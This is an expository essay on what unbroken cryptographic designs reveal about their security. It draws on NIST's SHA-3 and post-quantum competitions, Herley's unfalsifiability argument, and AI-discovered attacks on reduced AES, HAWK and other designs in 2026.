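In July 2026 Anthropic published a result that shows how much can depend on persistence. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts have studied it more than almost any other cipher. The best attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key. The best previous attack on a version reduced to seven rounds dated from 2013 and took about 2^99 steps.

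A researcher at Anthropic asked an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to improve on the published attacks. At first it would not work on the problem seriously, because it thought the attacks could not be improved. After its first runs against five, six and seven rounds of the cipher, it wrote that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find" in a cipher so heavily studied. The researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. Claude then rewrote its search instructions to require new ideas, and found some that helped in attacking six rounds.

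The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds. Over three days, he or she sent only three more substantive prompts, first telling the model to stop looking for simple attacks, then refusing its request to switch to a different cipher, and finally repeating that the aim was a hard result. The model then found the key idea. By the time it finished refining the attack a few days later, it had written about a billion tokens, or fragments of text, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

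Nasr and Carlini explain the attack in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. The attacker guesses some bytes of the key and uses them to strip away the outer rounds, exposing the four middle rounds. Those four rounds can produce only a small fraction of all conceivable output patterns, and the attacker lists the possible ones in an enormous table beforehand. If the exposed pattern is in the table, the guess was probably right. The 2013 attack had to guess nine bytes. Claude found a way to summarise the pattern that doesn't depend on one of these bytes, so the attacker needs to guess only eight, which means 256 times fewer guesses. Computing the summary takes extra work, but other savings offset it. The whole attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on how one counts them, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

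The model's first report was correct about easy attacks. The model had looked for them and there were none, so *d* was reasonably high for that kind of attack, but it was close to zero for an attack that would take a week of original work. Anyone who read the report as "there is nothing to find" would have treated a search for easy attacks as if it were also likely to detect harder ones. Human cryptanalysts had also missed the improvement for thirteen years, although the algebraic property of AES that it uses has been public since AES was designed.

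It is unclear how much this should lower confidence in AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called the attack a modest constant-factor improvement and noted that it needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. It also still reaches only seven rounds. And one success does not show how often long searches succeed. Anthropic described the strongest attacks it had found, so readers cannot tell how many equally long searches found nothing, which they would need to know to estimate *d*.

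Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) have seen models give up early in the same way. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* calls this "authority hallucination". A model reads that a route is blocked and stops, although the published obstacle may apply only to one version of the idea. (The group includes Xiaoyun Wang, whose attack on SHA-1 led to the SHA-3 competition.) They also found that models working together can come to share blind spots. To counter this, they had several models start separately before seeing one another's ideas, and they brought in a new model with no record of the earlier failures when all the current attempts shared an assumption.

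With this method, their models found a collision in six rounds of a reduced Keccak, a public challenge from Keccak's designers that had been unsolved since 2011. The attack took about 2^49 steps, where brute force takes about 2^80. The challenge version has an internal state half the size of SHA-3's and a digest of only 160 bits, so the result does not threaten SHA-3. But it came after fifteen years of failed attempts on a target that anyone could have attacked. The models' part of the work on this and twelve other results cost less than $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks.

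Green expected AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy and so hard to untangle, but public-key cryptography depends on a handful of neatly structured mathematical problems. Green thought too few people had studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that December may be an example. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

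### Herley's asymmetry

All of this assumes that a failed search for attacks is some evidence of security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one break shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because that would mean ruling out every future break. This seems to count against the assumption. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, trace the difficulty to the general problem of induction. Seeing a thousand white swans, for example, does not prove that all swans are white.

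A proof does not remove the difficulty, because it only establishes what follows from its assumptions, and whether a real system meets those assumptions still has to be checked by observation. Shabal's designers, for example, treated one component as ideal in their proof, and analysts then showed that it was not.

Herley is mainly interested in what this implies for protective measures. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, one would have to show that some system is secure without it. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so the claim cannot be refuted even if it is false. Herley says he used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer, since somebody might guess his tomorrow.

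Weaker claims, such as that a measure merely improves security, have nearly the same problem. If people who adopt the measure fare no better than people who don't, its supporters can reply that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats also fare equally well until a ship sinks. They can also say that the attack it protects against is rare. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any difference.

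As a result, security measures accumulate. People can always cite a new or even imagined attack as a reason to add one, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Each rule in that advice made sense as a defence against a particular attack, but nobody can follow them all. Someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 bits, as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

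The nervous criterion is open to this objection because no number of failed attacks on CubeHash could refute the claim that its symmetries might one day lead to a successful attack. An evaluator who waited for a refutation could reject any algorithm indefinitely.

Herley's argument concerns what observations can prove or refute, but an evaluator choosing among fourteen algorithms needs much less than proof. If a search has a 90% chance of finding a flaw that exists (*d* = 0.9), finding nothing divides the odds of a flaw by ten, although it doesn't prove that there is none. Herley himself acknowledges that probabilistic methods can be "very useful in practice", assuming realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources.

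His proof also has an exception, because a prediction that something will happen can be falsified if it has a deadline. NIST wanted SHA-3 to last at least twenty years after its selection in 2012, so the prediction that somebody will break it by 2032 is testable, although the answer will come too late for the people who had to choose the algorithm. But many earlier designs are already at least twenty years old, and one can count how many of them survived that long.

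The reply answers only part of Herley's complaint. He says that without a test, ranking security measures comes down to a subjective comparison of assumptions. The formula still needs two partly subjective figures. Two evaluators who start at 10% and 50% will end at about 1% and 9% after the same null result with *d* = 0.9. They still disagree about whether the algorithm is safe enough, but they now agree about how much the evidence should change their estimates. If they disagree about *d*, they can test the search on known flaws.

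The formula stops the ratchet only if the evaluators say beforehand what would satisfy them. For example, an evaluator might decide to accept a design once the estimated chance of a flaw is under 5%, and then work out what searches would be enough to bring the estimate that low. NIST did not say what kind of study would have settled the question of CubeHash's symmetries.

### The security margin

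A null result on a full algorithm is a yes-or-no observation, so it looks the same whether a hundred experts came close to an attack or nobody tried. Attacks on reduced versions help tell these cases apart. If analysts have broken seven rounds of a ten-round cipher and have failed for years to break eight, they have evidently tried hard, and they know roughly where their methods stop working. Cryptographers therefore report the number of rounds attacked alongside the total. Fluri and colleagues collected the best known attacks on several ciphers in practical use. The table shows five of these ciphers, with the newer figure from Nasr and Carlini for AES.

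| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Total rounds | Steps for the attack | Steps to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | about 2^90 | 2^128 |
| ChaCha | 7 | 20 | about 2^148 | 2^256 |
| Present-80 | 29 | 31 | about 2^79 | 2^80 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 | 32 | about 2^62 | 2^64 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 | 22 | about 2^61 | 2^64 |

(A more expensive attack on ChaCha gets half a round further.)

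Judging how close a cipher is to being broken requires both the number of rounds attacked and the work the attack saves. The attack on Present-80 reaches 29 of its 31 rounds, but it is only about twice as fast as trying every key, and it needs almost all the data that the cipher could ever encrypt under one key. The attack on AES covers a smaller share of the rounds but saves far more work.

Some rounds also add much more security than others. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on AES took about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Someone who knew only the first two figures might have expected about 2^64 for seven rounds, which is far too low. Extrapolating from slow progress can also make an attack look harder than it is. By 2011, after several years of work by many analysts, no one had found an actual collision for more than two rounds of Keccak.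 Dinur, Dunkelman and Shamir then combined two existing techniques and found collisions for four rounds within minutes on a single PC (*New attacks on Keccak-224 and Keccak-256*, 2011).

Attacks on reduced versions are also evidence both for and against an algorithm's security. They show that people have searched, which raises *d* and makes the lack of an attack on the full algorithm more reassuring. But they are more likely if the algorithm is weak. Whether they are reassuring on balance depends on how much work they took, which is why NIST worried more about Luffa than about Grøstl.

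In their 2011 report, Sönmez Turan and colleagues explained when it makes sense to extrapolate from such figures. The algorithm must already have had a significant amount of cryptanalysis, since otherwise a large margin may only mean that nobody has tried to reduce it. Its designers must also have provided a setting that analysts can adjust in fine steps. A break of one round out of two is much harder to interpret than a break of ten out of twenty, because with only two rounds analysts can't tell how close the attack came to breaking the second. Even ten out of twenty may mean little if the rounds differ greatly from one another.

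Some attacks work no matter how many rounds a hash function has, because they exploit its large-scale structure. The security margin against them is therefore either complete or zero. The distinguisher on Fugue's finalization was not quite of this type, but there too the number of rounds did not show how far Fugue was from being safe.

The margin also depends on the kind of attack. The evaluators credited ECHO with a margin of three rounds against collision attacks and "somewhat less" against distinguishers, although one distinguisher covered every round of ECHO's internal permutation. Whether ECHO's margin was three rounds or none depends on how much one thinks a distinguisher matters, and one can't decide that by counting rounds.

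### Keccak's added rounds

Designers can respond to a shrinking margin by adding rounds, as Keccak's did. The original submission had 18 rounds. Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Willi Meier then published distinguishers on its scrambling function, a practical one for nine rounds and one for sixteen that required a very large amount of computation. That left a margin of only two rounds, and the designers raised the number of rounds to 24.

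By the time NIST chose the finalists, Christina Boura and Anne Canteaut had extended the distinguisher to 18 rounds, enough to cover the whole of the original function, though it took about 2^1370 steps. A distinguisher on all 24 rounds soon followed, so the six extra rounds delayed a distinguisher on the full function very little. Keccak also had little need of those rounds to resist collisions. The practical collisions that Liu and colleagues list in 2026, fifteen years after the jump from two rounds to four, reach at most six rounds, and the six-round collisions are on challenge versions with short digests. NIST called the 18-round distinguisher a matter of theoretical interest only and credited Keccak with a high security margin.

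Keccak's designers came to think that they had given it more rounds than it needed. They write in *Strengths of Keccak* that it should still meet its security claim with half the rounds. They made this cut in two families of functions, which use Keccak's scrambling function with 12 rounds and are defined in RFC 9861, a technical specification for the internet. They acknowledge that the cut may seem frightening and that halving the rounds of AES would be a very different matter. The attack on five-round AES, which takes 2^16 steps, supports that distinction. They defend the cut to Keccak by pointing to the many attacks that others have published on reduced versions of it.

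Herley's ratchet seems to rule out this case, in which people removed a protective measure because of what they had observed. They had seen many capable people get stuck at about six rounds, year after year, and judged the chance of a sudden leap to be small enough, although nobody can observe that Keccak is secure with 12. These people designed the algorithm and have an interest in making it look strong and fast, and another cryptographer might want a few more rounds. SHA-3 itself still uses 24.

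## How often unbroken designs were broken later

One way to check a null result is to take a group of designs that nobody had broken by a certain date and count how many were broken in the years that followed. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) does this for NIST's post-quantum project, a later competition for encryption and signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. Of the schemes still unbroken after the first round of public review, a quarter were broken within the next five years.

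### The 69 post-quantum submissions

NIST posted 69 complete submissions in 2017. Its rules required that breaking any of them take at least as much computation as finding an AES-128 key by trying every possible key, which NIST estimated at about 2^143 elementary operations. Bernstein calls a submission broken if somebody has publicly shown that defeating its promised security takes less computation than that. He considers only the smallest version that the designers seriously proposed, and he ignores repairs made after 2017.

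Bernstein counts a scheme as unbroken when the literature leaves room for doubt. This matters most for schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The designers of Kyber, a lattice scheme that NIST later made a standard, estimated that attacking its smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations, and NIST's minimum lies inside that range. Bernstein repeatedly warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than those he reports.

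He compared all 69 submissions with the 48 that were still unbroken at the end of round 1 and the 28 that NIST chose in January 2019 for round 2. The last row of the table covers the unbroken submissions that NIST did not choose.

| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
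| Unbroken after round 1 but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Few of these failures were borderline. In 20 of the 33 cases somebody demonstrated the attack instead of estimating how much computation it would need, and some attacks took seconds. The mildest case is EMBLEM, which Bernstein counts as broken because the best attack needs about 1/128 of the minimum computation the rules allow.

If each scheme had a 90% chance of being secure and schemes failed independently, 12 or more failures among 48 would happen in about one in 450 competitions. Ten or more among the 28 that NIST chose would happen in about one in 4,000. Someone might reasonably have guessed that a scheme's chance of being secure was at least that high once it had survived a year of public attacks.

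Cryptanalysts broke 21 of the 69 submissions in the first round, which lasted about a year. That rate is close to Bernstein's earlier estimate, based on the 15 entries to the AES competition, that about a third of such designs are publicly broken within 12 months. Both figures describe new submissions. The 25% figure is more useful for judging a search that found no attack, because it describes schemes that had already passed such a search.

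### What the figures imply about expert selection

The failure rate fell when the broken schemes dropped out, as it had to, but rose from 25% to 36% when NIST chose 28 of the remaining 48 schemes. One would expect each stage of selection to lower it. NIST kept ten of the twelve schemes that later failed and only half of the 36 that did not. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 schemes would have done this badly less than one time in a hundred.

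That figure probably overstates the evidence. Bernstein computed the chance of a rather narrow outcome, at least ten failures among the chosen schemes and at most twelve overall. A more usual test takes the twelve failures as given. A random draw of 28 from the 48 schemes would then include ten or more of the twelve about 4% of the time.

Even the 4% figure assumes that the schemes failed independently, and Bernstein points out that they did not. Four of the ten NIST choices that failed used the same kind of error-correcting code and were broken together. A single attack broke two more, which were closely related and which NIST had merged. If each of these families counts as one scheme, 6 of NIST's 24 choices failed, compared with 2 of the 20 others. If the failures were spread at random, at least six of the eight would fall among NIST's choices nearly one time in five. So the data do not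 establish that NIST chose worse than chance, but they also give no sign that it chose better, even though it ranked security first.

Bernstein suggests that NIST may have given more weight to speed than to security, and that faster schemes may be weaker. In December 2010 NIST did the opposite, giving up very fast hash functions because of doubts about them. He also suggests that cryptanalysts pay more attention to schemes that NIST has chosen. If so, some of the 20 schemes it did not choose have flaws that nobody has looked for, and a few discoveries would reverse the result. If attacks broke six more of the 20 and no more of the 28 it chose, the rate for all 48 would be 37.5%, slightly above the rate for NIST's choices. Attention cannot explain the whole difference, because NIST dropped several schemes that closely resemble ones it kept, and attacks on one often apply to the other.

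Bernstein is not a neutral observer. He co-designed several of the submissions, and NIST dropped two of them, both versions of RSA with enormous keys, as too inefficient. He also published attacks on some of his rivals' schemes and went to court to get NIST's internal documents. But he reduced his freedom to pick convenient cases by using all the submissions and NIST's own selections. He published his data file, checked his list of first-round breaks against someone else's, and explained every difference. His counts are therefore easy to verify, and his involvement is a reason for caution mainly about how he explains them.

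The data have other limits. A scheme counted as broken may still be secure in a larger version, and designers repaired some of the other broken schemes. Most importantly, these were public-key schemes, which rely on structured mathematical problems that a single new idea can break. Hash functions have much less structure to exploit, so their failure rate could be quite different.

NIST's final choices look better. It selected Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for standards in 2022 and added HQC in 2025. Bernstein lists the 2017 versions of all five as unbroken. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because if each scheme had a one-in-four chance of being broken, all five would stay unbroken about 24% of the time. Bernstein also notes that any process that excludes schemes already broken has a perfect record on the day of the decision.

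None of the ten failures in NIST's second round became a standard. NIST did not foresee them in January 2019, but it took several more years to decide, during which other people found the attacks. This suggests that the experts helped mainly by waiting while the search for attacks continued. The SHA-3 panel had less room to wait because it had a 2012 deadline.

### SFLASH, Rainbow and SIKE

The best-known failures came late, after the schemes had official support. Jacques Patarin, Louis Goubin and Nicolas Courtois proposed the signature scheme SFLASH in 2001, based on a design they had introduced in 1998. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptography, recommended it in 2003 for cheap smart cards. In 2007, nine years after the basic design was introduced, Vivien Dubois, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Adi Shamir and Jacques Stern showed how to forge a signature on any message in about a second,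 after a few minutes of preparation that required only the public key.

Rainbow belonged to the same broad family, in which the public key is a system of quadratic equations that an attacker has to solve. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published it in 2005, and in 2020 NIST made it one of three finalists for a signature standard. It had been under scrutiny for 17 years when Ward Beullens broke the smallest version in February 2022. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, Beullens reports that his attack recovers the secret key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop.

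SIKE was an encryption scheme that used maps between elliptic curves. Its core idea dated from 2011. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study on 5 July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had an attack that broke the version meant to match the security of AES-128 in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack. Later improvements reduced the time to break a much larger version to 11 seconds.

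After eleven years and several rounds of NIST review, the absence of a known attack had looked like fairly strong evidence that SIKE was secure. The attack that broke it relied on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a part of mathematics few cryptographers knew. More years of study by the same people with the same tools might have added little evidence. The probability of finding this attack was low until somebody connected that mathematics to SIKE, and then it became high for two groups at once.

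A nervous evaluator could have named reasons to doubt all three schemes before they were broken. SFLASH was a repair of a scheme that Patarin himself had broken in 1995, and cryptanalysts broke SFLASH's first version in 2002. Beullens had already found faster attacks on Rainbow in 2020, although they were still far from practical. SIKE's public keys included extra points on its curves that the underlying problem did not require, and in 2017 Christophe Petit used such points to break unbalanced variants of the scheme.

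The broken schemes alone cannot show whether nervousness predicts a break, because people also published partial attacks and structural worries about schemes that remain unbroken, including the lattice schemes that NIST standardised. Any test of the criterion has to count those doubts too.

### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme submitted in response to NIST's 2022 call for additional signature schemes. It passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI system, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about project management.

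The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a way of rearranging the grid that leaves it looking the same. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it in an attack, but they had left open whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. NIST had a similar doubt about CubeHash, whose symmetries were public although nobody could turn them into a useful attack.

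Even the AI system nearly missed the attack. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and the first to examine the idea rejected it as infeasible. A second copy found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack. If the first copy had worked alone, the search might well have found nothing.

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to find its secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that a server with 96 processor cores found the key in about three hours and 42 minutes. The larger versions intended for real use are still too strong to break in practice, but the attack roughly halves their strength in bits too. Doubling the key size would restore that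 strength, but HAWK would lose the compactness that had made it attractive. SC Media still described HAWK as a candidate on 29 July, but the French report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* says that the developers had to withdraw it.

HAWK had no users to harm, and NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on them. Still, one week of machine work found a flaw that two years of review had missed. The reviewers were not careless, but a few specialists had to examine many schemes, so a promising but laborious idea could easily go untested.

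### How AI searches change older null results

An older null result shows that the people who searched at the time, with the tools they had, found no attack. The result remains true when a much stronger searcher comes along, but it is weaker evidence of whether anyone will find an attack in future. The new AI attack on seven-round AES was a mild example because it did not affect the full cipher, but two discoveries later in 2026 went further.

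The first was in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. The task is to decide whether the switches can be set so that at least one of the three positions in every rule is correct. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. Researchers found better methods, but in all of them the exponent still grew in proportion to *n*, so adding a fixed number of switches doubled the work. The hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, and computer scientists used it for nearly thirty years to argue that many other problems are hard.

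It was false. OpenAI announced a refutation by its AI model on 26 October 2026, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, which an internal Claude model had discovered. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Both companies had the result checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, and the group produced a clearer one before publication.

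The refutation provides no practical way to break a cipher. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches. No computer could store such a puzzle. The refutation matters here because the evidence for the hypothesis had consisted largely of failed attempts to beat it. That evidence looked strong because many capable people had worked on 3-SAT, but probably few had seriously tried to refute a hypothesis that most of the field found useful and plausible.

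Two companies refuted it at almost the same time, which suggests that the refutation was well within the new models' abilities. If a search of this kind had only a small chance of success, two successes so close together would be surprising. The searches were hardly independent, though, since the companies use similar methods and train their models on much of the same literature. Before these models, people either could not find the refutation or had not thought to look for it.

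The second discovery concerned cryptography in daily use. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In their joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they would finish moving their own systems to NIST's post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

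Nobody has officially named the algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected reports from well-connected people. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. These reports are unconfirmed, but if they are right, the flaw stayed publicly unknown through some four decades of work on elliptic-curve cryptography, far longer than SIKE's did.

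NIST has begun to revise what it infers from the older record. NIST (2026) wrote on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but that progress in AI made it "both prudent and urgent" to re-examine earlier projections. In Soghoian's summary, NIST also wants to reconsider how long the older encryption will remain adequate, and will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring it. The earlier projections were based on estimates of how soon someone would build a powerful quantum computer. They also depended, in effect, on no one finding a much better attack for ordinary computers in the meantime.

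Secrecy also weakens null results. An evaluator who hears of no attack usually takes this as a sign that none is known. Anthropic and OpenAI are, understandably, withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules that would give it a first look at future findings. If strong searchers report attacks to a government before they tell the public, the absence of a published attack becomes weaker evidence that none is known, especially for the most important algorithms.

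AI searches can also strengthen confidence. In November Anthropic gave outside cryptographers a set of results about lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reviewed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written for people who depend on lattice schemes. The main result was a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind NIST's standards use. Against those standards the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it much slower than known attacks, though CIRG expects people to improve it.

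Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" for the security of the unstructured schemes. It is also meaningful evidence under the odds formula, provided that the search had a fair chance of succeeding. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

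The results Anthropic has described so far vary widely between designs. Its model found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed about 2^86 steps. For SHA-1, the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash function Poseidon, the model found improvements of less than tenfold. This may mean that well-studied designs have fewer weaknesses left to find, or only that the model spent less time on them.

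### SHA-2 and the attack that did not come

SHA-2 is the best example of a reasonable fear that has so far not come true. NIST held the SHA-3 competition in case Wang's attack on SHA-1 led to one on SHA-2. By the time NIST chose Keccak in 2012, it regarded SHA-2 as secure and suitable for general use, and SHA-2 is still far more common than SHA-3.

Cryptanalysts have made slow progress against SHA-256, which repeats its basic step 64 times. In 2008 the best practical collisions covered 24 steps, and in 2024 Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and colleagues produced one for 31. At that rate a full collision would be a long way off, although the jump in attacks on Keccak in 2011 shows that such extrapolations can be unreliable. Nobody has published a collision for the full function in the quarter-century since its release.

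The fear about SHA-1 itself proved correct in February 2017, when researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first collision, twelve years after Wang described the method. The same evidence had led to two predictions, one based on an actual attack on the full algorithm and the other on the resemblance between two algorithms. Only the first has come true. A known attack that is impractical only because it needs too much computation tends to become practical, but an attack on one algorithm may never work on a related one.

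The lack of a serious attack on SHA-2 does not prove that NIST was wrong to worry about it. If the chance of one was, say, 20%, preparing for it may have been sensible even though it was unlikely. But anyone who refused to use SHA-2 after 2005 because they were nervous about it would have given up a sound hash function and had to wait until 2012 for NIST to select an alternative.

### Whether NIST's nervousness predicted attacks

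The five hash functions that NIST rejected largely because of possible future attacks have been public for 18 years. If the evaluators' doubts were good predictors, these five should have done worse since 2010 than the five finalists.

The most complete list of attacks on the candidates is *The SHA-3 Zoo*, which researchers at TU Graz in Austria kept during the competition. For each algorithm, it gives the best attack on the main properties NIST required, such as resistance to collisions and preimages. It lists only one attack on the five refused designs, a preimage attack on CubeHash, and only one on the finalists, a preimage attack on JH.

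Neither entry is much evidence about NIST's judgement. The attack on JH is barely faster than brute force and needs an impossible amount of memory. The attack on CubeHash works because each message block changes a fairly large part of the internal state. Bernstein had openly accepted this weakness because smaller blocks, which resist the attack better, make the algorithm slower. The attack does not depend on the symmetries that worried NIST, and nobody seems to have found a way to exploit those since. For Blue Midnight Wish, Shabal, Fugue and Luffa, the catalogue lists no attack on the full algorithm that defeats any of the main requirements.

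The catalogue is incomplete and old. For example, it has no entry for Hamsi, even though NIST rejected Hamsi mainly because of a second-preimage attack on the full algorithm. The later record for Keccak is much better because people have kept attacking it, but they have put no comparable effort into the designs that NIST rejected.

The catalogue lists an attack that finds collisions, preimages or second preimages for 27 of the 37 accepted entries that NIST dropped in July 2009, but for only two of the 14 it kept, JH and CubeHash. Many of those attacks were public before NIST made the cut, so the difference mostly shows that NIST dropped designs already known to be broken. Testing the "nervous" criterion is harder, because it concerns designs that looked unbroken when NIST decided.

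The two groups did equally well on that test, with no practical attack known on any of the five refused designs or any of the five finalists. The doubts about the refused designs may still have been justified. If each had a one-in-five chance of being broken in practice by now, and cryptanalysts had worked on them as hard as on Keccak, all five would still have survived about one time in three. Ten designs are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference in risk.

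Cryptanalysts also worked less hard on the designs that NIST refused. An attack on Keccak would threaten a standard and make the attacker's reputation, while an attack on Fugue would interest mainly historians of the competition. If work since 2010 had only a 10% chance of exposing a flaw in a refused design, the design's survival should lower the estimated probability of a flaw only from 33% to about 31%. The attention effect that Bernstein suspects in the post-quantum project would make NIST's choices look worse than they are. It may do the same for the hash functions, because flaws in the refused designs are less likely to be found.

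AI systems could now be used to test NIST's judgment without waiting for new attacks to appear. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, and the new collision on reduced Keccak was one of thirteen results that together cost less than $1,000 in model fees. Researchers could give the same AI system the same budget for each of the ten hash functions and publish every attempt, including the failures. If it broke Shabal and Luffa much sooner than Skein and BLAKE, that would be real evidence that NIST's evaluators had noticed actual weaknesses.

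## What the caution cost

Nobody has broken any of the five hash functions that NIST rejected out of nervousness, so users may have given up something, mainly speed, for no benefit. Cryptographers measure speed in processor cycles per byte of message, so lower figures are better. In 2010 NIST took most of its software figures from eBASH, a benchmarking project that still measures the old candidates. The table gives results for long messages on two Intel processors. Those for the Xeon E3-1225, from 2011, come from eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026), and those for the Xeon E3-1275 V3, from 2013, come from an earlier eBASH page with the same title (2025). The number after each name is the digest length in bits, and SHA3 is the standardized form of Keccak.

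| Hash function | What became of it | Cycles per byte, 2011 processor | Cycles per byte, 2013 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Midnight Wish-512 | refused in 2010 | 3.82 | 3.08 |
| Shabal-512 | refused in 2010 | 5.61 | 5.06 |
| BLAKE-512 | finalist | 6.21 | 6.28 |
| Skein-512 | finalist | 6.28 | 5.23 |
| SHA-512 | existing standard (SHA-2) | 7.98 | 5.29 |
| SHA-256 | existing standard (SHA-2) | 11.48 | 7.79 |
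| SHA3-256 | winner | 11.79 | 8.72 |
| Grøstl-512 | finalist | 12.92 | 13.06 |
| JH-512 | finalist | 13.12 | 13.19 |
| SHA3-512 | winner | 22.13 | 16.64 |

On the 2011 processor, Blue Midnight Wish takes about 1.2 seconds to hash a gigabyte, SHA-512 takes 2.6 and SHA3-512 takes 7.1. Blue Midnight Wish is therefore nearly six times as fast as the winner at this digest length, but nervousness explains only a small part of the gap. NIST kept BLAKE and Skein in the competition, and both take about 6.2 cycles per byte. It rejected Blue Midnight Wish, which is about 2.4 cycles per byte faster than BLAKE, and Shabal, which is 0.6 faster. The other 16 cycles per byte between Blue Midnight Wish and the winner come from NIST's choice of Keccak over BLAKE in 2012.

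Shabal's advantage was also short-lived. On the 2013 processor, Shabal is only about 3% faster than Skein and 4% faster than SHA-512, which was already in use. NIST gave up no software speed on these machines by rejecting the other three candidates. CubeHash, at Bernstein's recommended setting, takes 8.49 cycles per byte on the older processor, which is slower than BLAKE or Skein. Luffa and Fugue, with 256-bit digests, are slower than SHA-256.

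### What NIST got instead

NIST had hoped for a hash function at least as secure as SHA-2 and significantly more efficient. After studying the fourteen candidates, Sönmez Turan and colleagues conceded that such a gain "was not easily attainable" while meeting the security requirements. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2012 that none of the finalists offered "really compelling improvements" over SHA-2. A critic could fairly argue that, for software on large computers, NIST had eliminated the improvement it wanted, since Blue Midnight Wish ran twice as fast as SHA-512 on the 2011 processor. In hardware, however, Blue Midnight Wish had below-average speed for its circuit area, and it needed a lot of memory on small devices.

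Keccak's strength is in hardware. Its operations are simple manipulations of single bits, and a circuit can carry out many of them at once. Engineers usually judge a hashing circuit by its throughput divided by its area, because chip area is limited and costs money. Chang and colleagues found that Keccak had a clear advantage over the other finalists on this measure and did much better than SHA-2. They judged it broadly competitive with SHA-2 in software.

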